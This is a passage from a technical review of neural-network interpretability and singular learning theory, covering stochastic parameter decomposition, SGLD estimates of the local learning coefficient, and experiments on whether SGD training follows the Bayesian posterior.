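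Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but their method needed a full copy of the network's parameters for every component and worked only for a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses less computation by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, which allows for superposition. A small trained function predicts each piece's importance on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. This method recovered the mechanisms of the earlier toy models and of two harder models.

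In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Besides random multipliers, they used an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces to weaken. The decomposition had capacity for 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. When they varied the capacity by a factor of eight, the number of pieces in use (by a different count) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, a rival method that trains sparse substitutes for a network's layers, used more features as their capacity grew, by splitting broad features into narrow ones.

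Many of the pieces had recognisable roles that did not match the architecture's divisions. For example, one pair in the second attention layer directed attention to recent words in several heads. Removing one of the two weakened that attention across the heads, so a single head would have been the wrong unit for describing this behaviour.

The reconstruction is far from complete. The original model's loss was 2.71. With only the important pieces active, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, which is about what the model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. Under the standard training methods, the decomposition lost less performance than transcoders for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both used the same training objective. The adversary also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. The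 KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, though they do not want complete robustness, since an adversary can also exploit noise in unused parts.

One test shows why combinations matter. The model gave a closing angle bracket in a short formula a probability of 0.547, which fell to 0.015 when the researchers removed the relevant pieces of one attention layer. When they repeated the removal in a reduced circuit, with every piece outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed near 1, as if the layer were irrelevant. When the adversary could switch outside pieces back on, the probability dropped to 0.021.

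The researchers also changed the output of one piece by hand, which made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. A conventional low-rank update trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose a favourable case.

### Where curvature and structural Bayesianism disagree

If curvature is enough, half the Hessian's rank should be close to λ at a sensible tolerance, and adding higher-order terms should hardly change which parts one finds. Bushnaq and Mendel's paper does not claim this as a theorem and warns that λ and the rank can differ. But the interaction basis can only work if second-order terms contain most of the usable information. The basis does not require a posterior or a limit of infinite data.

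Structural Bayesianism implies that the higher-order terms also contain structure. In a Turing machine's code, an entry that the machine can misread once without harm has zero curvature, and so does an entry that it never uses, but only the first can add to λ. A method based on curvature would discard both as redundant, although the machine uses the first in a computation that tolerates some errors. The same could happen in a network whose parts back each other up. A comparison of curvature with higher-order terms in the language model Pythia-1B gives some evidence about how often it does.

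The adversarial method of 2026 only partly fits the curvature view, because it removes whole pieces in combination and can detect a backup that the Hessian misses. It still has no general way to measure how simple a piece is. Bushnaq and colleagues use low rank and infrequent use as proxies for simplicity, and consider a principled measure an open problem. Counting constrained directions should be enough on the curvature view, but on Murfet and Troiani's view one would need the learning coefficient itself, and therefore a way to measure it in networks whose loss nobody can write down as a polynomial.

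## Can the local posterior of a trained network be measured?

The only general method for computing λ exactly is a resolution of singularities, which is intractable for large networks. Researchers instead sample from the local posterior and estimate λ from the average rise in loss. Experiments on real networks therefore depend on whether the samples reflect the geometry around the trained weights.

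### From samples to a learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues sample from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where w* is the trained setting of the weights. The first term in the exponent is the tempered likelihood. The second is a Gaussian pull towards w*, which replaces the small ball of the theory because a sampler can't easily respect a hard boundary. Their estimate of the local learning coefficient is

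λ̂ = nβ · (average Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of parameters with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε), so the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400, so samples around a solution with λ = 1,000 have an average excess loss of about 0.014.

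The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step the sampler computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch B of the data and updates the weights by

w ← w + (η/2)·[−nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w* − w)] + √η·ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. A step costs about as much as a training step. More careful samplers use the gradient on the whole dataset and reject some moves to correct numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lau and colleagues found that such a sampler and SGLD gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

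### How the settings can mislead

The inverse temperature β determines the scale at which the sampler explores the loss. Watanabe's theory gives β = 1/log n. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that any fixed multiple of this value is also valid for large n, and that researchers often use other values because SGLD behaves better. At finite n, the choice affects the estimate. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the exact λ is 1/2, but the estimate is about 0.27 when nβ is 100 and about 0.49 when nβ is a million. The temperature is higher when nβ is 100, and the samples spread so far that the quartic term outweighs the quadratic one.

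The localisation strength γ has to keep the samples near w* without overriding the loss. If it is too small, the chain can wander into a region of lower loss, and the estimate can even become negative. If it is too large, the samples mostly reflect the pull. Along a direction in which the loss rises as ½hw², the estimate should gain 1/2 but gains only

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

With γ = 100 and nβ = 72,400, a direction of curvature h = 0.001 adds 0.21 to the estimate of λ. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 for troublesome chains, though they used 100 in two of their experiments. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the Gaussian and ball versions have the same λ under suitable conditions on γ.

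Step size and chain length work together. If one ignores the pull and the noise from the batches, the same direction contributes

½ · (1 − exp(−ηnβht))

after t small steps from w*. A chain that is too short, or whose steps are too small, therefore underestimates λ, and flatter directions take longer to count. Steps that are too large cause the opposite error. When ηnβh reaches 2, the direction eventually contributes 1 instead of 1/2, and at 4 the chain diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, while the flattest directions that matter determine how long the chain must run.

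Lau and colleagues discard the early part of each chain and advise running it until the loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can indicate serious underestimation. They also monitor how often a sampler that can reject moves would have accepted the chain's moves, and aim for 90 to 95 per cent. They advise increasing the step size when acceptance is too low, but this appears to be reversed, because larger steps produce more numerical error.

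Flat directions raise a different problem. In the experiments of Lau and colleagues on networks of 100 million parameters, η was 2·10⁻⁸, γ was 1 and the chain had 50,000 steps. Over that many steps, noise moves a weight by about 0.03 along an exactly flat direction. The pull would eventually limit the spread to about 1, but only after some 50 million steps. In such directions, the samples stay local because the chain is short, and γ has almost no effect. Researchers have separately examined, in Pythia-1B, how far samples can move before they stop describing the trained network.

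Rescaling a ReLU network leaves the exact λ unchanged but can change the estimate, because the sampler's steps and the Gaussian pull affect the original and rescaled networks differently. Lau and colleagues obtained a stable estimate over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but they set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. In practice, a sampler has to estimate suitable step sizes from the gradients.

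### Networks with known coefficients

Deep linear networks are a useful test because theoretical values of λ are known for them. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with no nonlinearity, so it computes the same functions as a single matrix, but its parameter space is degenerate. Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found that the estimates closely matched the theoretical values. However, the theoretical value was the smallest λ among all the optimal parameters, so it is only a lower bound on λ at the parameter they tested.

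*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing parameters whose own λ is known. Parameters that compute the same function can have different λ, as when the product of two 2×2 matrices is fitted to a target of zero. If the first matrix is zero and the second is invertible, the loss constrains the four entries of the first, and λ = 2. If both matrices are zero, several families of solutions meet, and λ = 3/2. The Hessian is zero at that point, so estimating λ as half the Hessian's rank would give 0 instead of 3/2.

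Their "special" parameters have the smallest λ possible for the task, like the pair of zero matrices. They generated these for networks of roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Their "generic" parameters are usually less degenerate, and computing λ for them requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so they tested these only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Each test used a million examples, γ = 1, β = 1/log n and only the last tenth of a single 50,000-step chain.

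Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers: plain SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size of each weight to its recent gradients (RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that add momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). All five seemed able to reach an average relative error of zero at some step size. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of average error and spread. With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. The advantage of the adaptive samplers was less clear at 100,000 parameters, and smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

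An average error of zero at the best step size is weak evidence that a sampler is reliable. Estimates tend to be too low for small steps and too high for large ones, so a step size in between can give the correct value, but nobody can identify that step size without already knowing the answer. It is more useful for a sampler to be accurate over a wide range of step sizes and to fail obviously when it fails. When its steps are too large, RMSPropSGLD produces absurdly high estimates and spikes in the loss, whereas AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSPropSGLD partly for this reason. On single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, its estimates were also more consistent across step sizes than those of SGLD, although there were no exact values to check them against.

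Many applications only need to know which of two estimates is larger, and the adaptive samplers also did better at this over a wider range of step sizes. But the networks within one class vary greatly in size. In the 10-million-parameter class, the permitted widths and depths give networks of between half a million and 80 million parameters, so many pairs are easy to order, and comparing checkpoints of a single network is harder.

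The errors also depended on the degeneracy being measured. In the small networks, every sampler's estimates varied more at special parameters than at generic ones. SGLD was accurate at generic parameters but too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers were systematically too high at generic parameters, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. A difference between two estimates could therefore partly come from a change in the sampler's bias.

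The benchmark also covers only some kinds of degeneracy. In deep linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent constraints on the largest nearby family of solutions. These networks have no minima like the isolated one of w⁴, where the single parameter is constrained but λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore warn against extrapolating from them.

Theory also doesn't guarantee that the samplers work. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast whenever N is greater than one. The Gaussian pull also allows samples at any distance, whereas Watanabe's theorem requires a bounded region. Which region a chain effectively explores is a central open issue, according to Hitchcock and Hoogland.

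### Trained networks are not exact minima

The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the average loss L. Training instead reduces the loss on a finite sample, and usually stops before reaching a minimum of that loss either. If the loss at w* is δ above the bottom of its basin, a chain that samples the basin properly will give an estimate that is too low by nβδ. With nβ = 72,400, an excess of 0.0001 lowers the estimate by about 7, and an excess of 0.01 lowers it by about 724.

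Lau and colleagues trained deep linear networks by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps and estimated λ at the resulting parameters about as accurately as at the exact solutions. They also saw no harm from using the same data to find w* and to estimate λ. But this is a favourable case, because a network of the same kind generated the data without noise, so training could approach a perfect fit. By contrast, many of the weights in a language model halfway through training could still change in ways that lower the loss.

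Chen and Murfet suggest why estimates can be reliable even when a language model's weights are not at a minimum of the loss. Much of what the model has not yet learned may consist of patterns too rare to affect the sampler. If so, the weights can be close to a minimum for the patterns that do affect the sampler.

### Which data distribution does the estimate describe?

λ also depends on the true distribution of the data, which nobody knows for natural language. Chen and Murfet address both problems by dividing this distribution into patterns of different strength. They start from a table of the probabilities q(y|x) that a continuation y follows a context x, and apply a singular value decomposition, weighted by how often each context occurs. This expresses the table as a sum of modes, each of which links a pattern of contexts to a pattern of continuations and has a singular value that measures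 its strength.

Suppose the context x is always followed by y, and y never follows anything else. This pair forms its own mode with singular value √q(x), which is 0.01 if x has probability 0.0001. Other modes can combine many contexts with similar continuations.

Chen and Murfet then remove the modes below a cut-off. They define the effective true distribution as the probability distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those that use only the remaining modes. They prove that LLC estimates are insensitive to the removed modes, under assumptions about how weakly the model responds to small modes. The estimate therefore describes the geometry for the effective distribution. A network that could still improve on rare patterns may be at a minimum of the loss for the effective distribution, though not for the full one.

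The noise in the SGLD update can hide the effect of a rare pattern. Suppose that changing a weight could improve the prediction of a pattern that makes up a fraction q of the data, with a slope of 1 per occurrence. With the settings for 100 million parameters above, the gradient moves this weight by about 36q over the whole chain, while the noise moves it by about 0.03. The gradient's effect is therefore about a thousandth of the noise for a pattern that occurs once in a million examples, and about eleven times the noise for one that occurs once in a hundred. Increasing β strengthens the gradient relative to the noise, which is why Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a dial for resolution.

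This argument justifies the estimates by reinterpreting what they measure. The cut-off depends on the sampler's settings as well as the data, so two researchers who use different temperatures may be studying different effective distributions. The argument also fails if the network has missed a strong pattern, because the chain can then find that pattern, which lowers the estimate. If a network behaves differently after a very rare phrase, the structure responsible may contribute nothing to the estimate. This limits the use of the LLC for safety, where rare behaviour can matter most.

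### Compressibility in larger language models

For large transformers, researchers have to compare the estimate with another quantity that should depend on λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses compression. It first proves that, if the model can represent the true distribution exactly and some technical conditions hold, there is a code for n examples whose excess length is λ log n to leading order. The sender describes a distribution to limited precision and then encodes the data with it. A distribution that occupies more parameter volume has a shorter description.

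They connect this with quantisation, which stores each weight at one of a limited number of levels, by a less formal argument. If d weights lie on a grid with spacing s, each cell has a volume of about s^d. Requiring this to be no larger than V(ε), the volume of acceptable parameters, gives the number of bits per weight as approximately

b = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A higher λ should therefore require more bits, although a cell with the right volume can still have the wrong shape. For the loss w₁² with a second weight w₂ that doesn't affect the loss, λ is 1/2 and the formula gives 4 bits per weight at ε = 2⁻¹⁶. The resulting square cells are much wider than the strip of acceptable parameters, so rounding can raise the loss to 64 times the tolerance. Staying within the tolerance with equal spacing in both coordinates requires about 8 bits per weight, even for w₂.

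Urdshals and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they clipped extreme weights, rounded all weights to equally spaced levels and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by at most 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bent near it, and they report similar results for other values. They estimated the LLC separately with an adaptive form of SGLD.

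Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. The relation was nearly linear over a large part of training, and for the models in the main comparison a straight line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation there (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints, and in the additional Pythia models, too, the relation is linear only over parts of training. For other kinds of compression, such as replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones, Urdshals and colleagues describe the correlation as close, but linear only in some cases.

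The high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise during training, and two rising curves often correlate strongly. The theory is also only a rough guide at a tolerance of ε = 0.5. At that value, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula would give at most half a bit per weight, and the terms it omits must matter a lot. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the reported fits use the number of levels itself.

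Urdshals and colleagues consider the result an independent check that LLC estimates capture meaningful information about complexity at this scale. It is good evidence that the estimates are not just numerical noise. But quantisation and SGLD both perturb many weights slightly, and both measures depend on how much the loss then rises. If the loss is roughly quadratic and the SGLD chain is too short for most directions to contribute fully to the estimate, both increases in loss grow with the total curvature. The two measures could then agree even if the exponent λ cannot be inferred from either.

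This concern also applies to image classifiers. Lau and colleagues found that training a ResNet-18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. They ran chains of 2,500 or 3,000 steps with η = 2·10⁻⁷ and discarded the first 90 per cent. Assuming 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, a direction with curvature of about 0.3 would have contributed only about half as much to the estimate as it should. The lower estimates may therefore partly reflect lower curvature, which does not change λ.

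Varying nβ could help to separate the two explanations. If the volume follows a single power law over the range that the samples explore, a chain that has run long enough gives the same λ̂ at every nβ. If the chain is too short for most directions to contribute to the estimate, λ̂ rises with nβ even though the network is the same. A rise can also mean that weaker patterns in the data have begun to affect the estimate, so one would have to lengthen the chain at each nβ until λ̂ stopped changing. Urdshals and colleagues say that the main limitations of their method are its sensitivity to the sampler's settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values.

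## Do trained networks follow the posterior's preference among solutions?

Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, computing each step from a small random batch of the data. SGD does not use the posterior to choose weights, so it could settle in a solution that holds almost none of the posterior mass.

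If training diverged from the posterior's preference among solutions, structural Bayesianism would be only partly undermined. The local posterior around a trained network could still reflect the network's algorithm, since one can sample near any network however it was produced. But differences in λ would no longer predict which of several algorithms a network learns. The functional view would also be affected, because Skalse's explanation of why networks generalise assumes that training roughly resembles a random draw from the parameters that fit. Without that assumption, the bias towards good functions has to come from the training process. The curvature view would be affected least, because its methods can decompose any network that training produces. It would lose only the argument that modular networks have an advantage because they have more posterior weight.

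### What theory establishes about gradient descent

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. It adds that SGD is closer to Bayesian learning than it appears, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. However, different approximations of the same rule may not find the same solutions.

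The connection is firmer for Langevin dynamics, the continuous process behind SGLD, which combines downhill motion with random noise of equal strength in every direction. This process preserves the density proportional to exp(−βV), where V is the loss on a fixed dataset and β is the factor that multiplies it (nβ in the notation used so far). That density is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. Given enough time and a bounded region to move in, the process visits solutions in proportion to their posterior mass, but this may take far longer than any training run.

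Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied what the process does on the way. He assumes that it starts at a setting with zero loss and that β is large, so it stays close to the set of solutions and moves randomly along it. For example, if V = x⁴y², both coordinate axes consist of solutions. Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x-axis, where the loss rises with y², and 1/4 on the y-axis, where it rises with x⁴. At a point x on the x-axis, the process can move sideways by a distance proportional to 1/x² before the loss matters. There is more room closer to the origin, so random kicks carry the process towards the origin more often than away from it. Averaged over the fast sideways movements, the pull towards the origin is 2/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Once the process reaches the origin, it continues along the y-axis and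 does not return to the x-axis.

Larsson derives this example heuristically. For analytic losses in general, he sorts the solutions into classes by λ and multiplicity. He proves that the Dirichlet form, which characterises the process, converges to a separate limit on each class once rescaled. In the limit, the process can leave a class only by reaching a more degenerate one or by leaving the region under study. This suggests that the process drifts towards the lowest λ it can reach.

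He does not prove that the process converges to this limit, or that the motions on different classes join into one. The theorem also excludes non-analytic losses, including those of many ReLU networks. It applies only to noise of equal strength in all directions, whereas the noise in SGD comes from the choice of batch and depends on the current weights. Where every example has zero loss, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes and plain SGD would stop instead of drifting. The theorem covers movement along connected solutions and does not compare solutions separated by a barrier of higher loss.

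The closest earlier result to Larsson's is from 2022, when Li and colleagues proved that SGD drifts towards lower curvature along a smooth set of solutions, if the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves the set. All the solutions on such a set have the same λ, so λ does not reflect this preference. The posterior also favours lower curvature, but only through the terms of the free energy that stay bounded as n grows.

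Hennick and De Baerdemacker (*Almost Bayesian*, 2025) observe that late in training, weights move away from their starting point more slowly than Langevin noise would carry them. They therefore model SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which λ affects how freely the weights can move. Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the model's steady-state distribution is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D is a diffusion coefficient. This is again a tempered posterior, with 1/D in place of nβ. The derivation assumes large batches and the same D in all directions.

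This result holds only where λ is constant, so it does not settle how SGD chooses between solutions with different λ. It also does not justify treating training steps as examples. In Bayesian inference, each new example raises n and shifts the balance from λ towards the loss, but once SGD is in a steady state, further steps do not change 1/D. Theorems therefore describe the posterior and, incompletely, an idealised kind of training. The idea that ordinary SGD passes through solutions in the order the posterior favours them as n grows is an analogy that only experiments can support.

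### Polygons in training

Chen and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of transition in this analogy. In a Bayesian transition, most of the posterior mass moves from one solution to another as the number of training examples n grows. In a dynamical transition, n is fixed and a training run moves from one critical point to another. The loss has zero slope at a critical point, so training slows down nearby and the loss curve plateaus. They looked for both in the toy model of superposition, their network that arranges six inputs as a polygon in the plane.

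They catalogued 18 families of critical points, all variants of squares, pentagons and hexagons. They trained networks on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20 and for 4,500 passes through the data, starting near a square. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from posterior samples for n = 100. The loss plateaued at values that matched the losses of the catalogued critical points, and the estimated λ rose whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate points, so the order of the estimates is more informative than their values.

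One path led from a square to the ordinary pentagon, then to a pentagon with a positive bias for the omitted input. With this bias, the network outputs the omitted input's average value, 1/12, instead of zero. The second transition lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.062 and raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

Chen and colleagues never observed training move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior shifts from one to the other between 600 and 700 examples. If the crossover is at 600, the free energy formula gives the hexagon more than a thousand times the pentagon's mass at 1,000 examples, the size of the training set. The step from the first pentagon to the second also seems to go against the posterior at that size. The lower loss reduces the free energy by 1,000 × 0.0069 = 6.9, but the higher λ raises it by 1.5 × log 1,000 = 10.4. On these two terms alone, the second pentagon has more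 mass than the first only above about 1,600 examples. The smaller terms might change this comparison, but in this model SGD evidently need not end up where the posterior for its own training set has most of its mass.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that training must follow the posterior's preference among solutions. They argue that solutions may be far apart or have high barriers between them, so a Bayesian transition need not have a counterpart in training. Their *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis* is that for every transition that occurs in training, the posterior makes the same transition at some n. Their analysis supports this for all the transitions they observed except two between variants of the square, where it is inconclusive.

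The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because it mainly excludes steps that lower both the loss and λ. If one solution has a lower loss and a higher λ than another, the two leading terms will usually balance at some n, whatever the size of the training set.

### Stages of transformer training

For larger networks, nobody has a catalogue of solutions. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used LLC estimates to find stages without one. They trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on in-context linear regression, where the network has to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. Then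 they checked whether the network's structure or behaviour changed between the boundaries. For the language model, which reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words), they found these stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
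| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The regression transformer first learned to always predict zero, which is the best guess that ignores the examples. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. From then until step 320,000, it became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Runs from other random initializations went through similar stages in both settings.

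Standard Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries in the regression transformer. This is evidence against the simplest measures of curvature, but not necessarily against curvature in general. Each direction normally contributes at most about 1/2 to an LLC estimate, so the estimate can behave differently from total curvature even when the loss is exactly quadratic.

The LLC estimate fell in the third stage of the language model and in the third and fourth stages of the regression transformer. These stages are the most interesting for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. In the regression transformer, many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales activations before the output, went to zero. Changes to many other parameters then no longer affected the output, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the fall. Meanwhile, the network kept improving on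 typical sequences. Taken at face value, these stages are steps towards both lower loss and lower λ, which the hypothesis excludes. But the estimates come from checkpoints that are not minima of the loss, so λ itself may not have fallen.

Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower λ at constant loss also reduces the free energy, but they consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem. They describe the connection with Bayesian inference as an analogy and leave it to future work to establish whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure. The 2025 journal version of the paper replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

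### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the regression task with two known solutions. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random vector with eight entries and y is t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, comes from a fixed list of M vectors and stays the same throughout the sequence. The transformer predicts each y from the pairs before it.

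A network can memorise the list and predict with an average of the M tasks, weighted by how well each fits the pairs so far. Alternatively, it can ignore the list and use ridge regression, a form of least squares that gives the best predictions when t is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For every finite M, the specialised solution, which memorises the list, has the lower loss on the training tasks, but only ridge regression works well on new ones. As M grows, the specialised solution has to store more tasks, and its advantage in training loss shrinks.

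Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one on unlimited tasks. Networks with M up to 128 ended close to the specialised solution, and networks with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. The two values tested in between, 182 and 256, gave intermediate results. When M was between 16 and 128, the networks learned a general method and then lost it. Their loss on new tasks first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose again, as Panwar and colleagues had found earlier.

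To see the detour in behaviour on a familiar task, the researchers recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 sequences and applied PCA to all the training runs together. At small M, the runs went straight to the specialised solution. As M increased, they bent further towards ridge regression on the way. The two plotted components account for 27.5 per cent of the variance, so the plot omits most of the variation in the networks' predictions.

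Carroll and colleagues explain the detour by the free energy trade-off, treating training time as n. When M is small, the specialised solution has both lower loss and lower λ, so training should go straight to it. At intermediate M, the specialised solution still has lower loss but has higher λ, so ridge regression should come first. At large M, the difference in loss is so small that the switch would come only after training ends.

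LLC estimates partly support this account. The estimate for the specialised solution rises with M and overtakes the estimate for ridge regression at about the values of M where the detour first appears. But it levels off above M = 32, even though the list keeps getting longer, and the researchers suspect that the networks only approximate the specialised solution. Their estimate for ridge regression comes from networks that ended training at that solution, at large M, so it is uncertain whether the temporary ridge-like stage at smaller M has the same λ.

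The analogy fails more clearly at large M. The free energy formula implies that, for any finite M, the posterior favours the specialised solution once n is large enough, because n multiplies that solution's advantage in loss. In the experiments, networks above the threshold stayed at the ridge regression solution throughout training. The researchers consider limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between training and Bayesian inference as possible explanations, but reach no conclusion.

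The simple trade-off also doesn't easily explain *grokking*, the opposite change, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general solution with the same loss and lower complexity. The two leading terms would favour the general solution from the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest that lower-order terms could account for the delay.

Rival explanations do not involve parameter volume. They concern a related classification task, in which a network can use either the examples in its input or labels it has memorised. As Carroll and colleagues summarise them, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose that networks learn to use the examples faster than they memorise labels, and that regularisation aimed at this mechanism can later cause a switch to memorised labels. Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that using the examples is more accurate for rare classes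 until the network has trained on those classes enough for memorised labels to become more accurate.

Differences in learning speed might also produce the detour in regression. The network can learn ridge regression from every training sequence, but only one sequence in M comes from any particular task on the list. A larger M would then delay the specialised solution, as the experiments found, even if λ had no effect. The loss curves alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. A better test would change the λ of one solution while keeping the two losses equal.

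### Two algorithms with equal training loss

Wang and Murfet ran a test of this kind in 2026, using a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues. A transformer receives an even number of brackets, up to 40, and must decide whether they are correctly nested. Each sequence corresponds to a path that starts at height zero, rises one step for each opening bracket and falls one step for each closing bracket. If the brackets are correctly nested, the path ends at height zero and never goes below it.

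The training data contain no incorrectly nested sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". Two rules therefore classify all the training data correctly. *Nested* checks whether the brackets are correctly nested, while *Equal-Count* checks only whether the two numbers are equal. A network's accuracy on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. It is near 1 for *Nested*, which correctly rejects them, and near 0 for *Equal-Count*, which accepts them.

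Wang and Murfet wanted to find training data that would raise the LLC of one algorithm relative to the other. For 30 of Li and colleagues' trained networks, they estimated how the LLC would change if each of 1,024 training sequences were given more weight, a response called a susceptibility. They then compared the three networks with the highest accuracy on the omitted sequences (all above 0.91) with the three with the lowest (all below 0.12).

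The sequences with the largest differences fell into two recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and spend at least as much of their path below zero as above it. According to the measurements, almost nested sequences raise the LLC of *Nested*, and almost equal sequences raise the LLC of *Equal-Count*. The sequences with the most extreme differences in the *Equal-Count* direction were correctly nested, but Wang and Murfet found them hard to interpret and instead used incorrect sequences that were nearly as extreme.

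The original dataset had 200,000 sequences, half of them correctly nested. For one new dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 incorrect sequences with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For the other, they removed 67,100 incorrect sequences and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones. Both algorithms still classify every sequence in the new datasets correctly. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining ten random starts with ten orderings of the data:

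| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested | Rises for *Nested*, hardly changes for *Equal-Count* | 0.004 |
| More almost equal | Falls for both, more for *Nested* | 0.497 |

All 100 networks learned *Equal-Count* when the data contained more almost nested sequences, and the share that learned *Nested* rose when it contained more almost equal ones. Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but in the second case the data lowered the LLC of *Nested* instead of raising the LLC of *Equal-Count* as planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that such a large change in the data may be too large for their linear approximation to hold. They attribute the smaller effect of the almost equal sequences to their already being more common (about 3,700 in 100,000 random sequences, compared with 500 almost nested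 ones).

This is the most direct evidence so far that local geometry can distinguish two algorithms and that training responds to the difference. It is much weaker evidence that training samples from the posterior. If it did, a difference of 1 in λ should give odds of 200,000 to one with 200,000 examples, and nearly all networks trained on the original data should have learned the same algorithm. Instead, some learned one and some learned the other. A split of 70 to 30 would require a difference in λ of only about 0.07, unless the smaller terms offset a larger difference. More likely, the random start and the order of the data decide the outcome for many networks, and the geometry shifts the odds.

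The losses may not have been exactly equal either. Wang and Murfet treat both algorithms as having zero training loss, but a network with perfect accuracy can still have a loss above zero, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident the network is. At this n, a loss difference of 0.0001 per example would change the posterior odds by a factor of nearly 500 million. Wang and Murfet describe the connection between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis. They cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2021) as partial support and count their own results as further evidence.

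The only control was the original dataset. The paper reports no dataset with the same number of randomly chosen replacements or with near-misses selected by a different criterion. This matters because both results have a simpler possible explanation, which is that each dataset makes one cue more useful early in training. An almost nested sequence goes below zero only at the very end, so a network that has to reject many of them gets less help from looking for dips than from an exact count. An almost equal sequence has nearly equal counts but spends much of its path below zero, so looking for dips works well. The LLC might measure this usefulness, in which case this explanation does not conflict with the one based on the LLC. Separating them would require sequences for which the LLC and the usefulness of the cues give opposite predictions.

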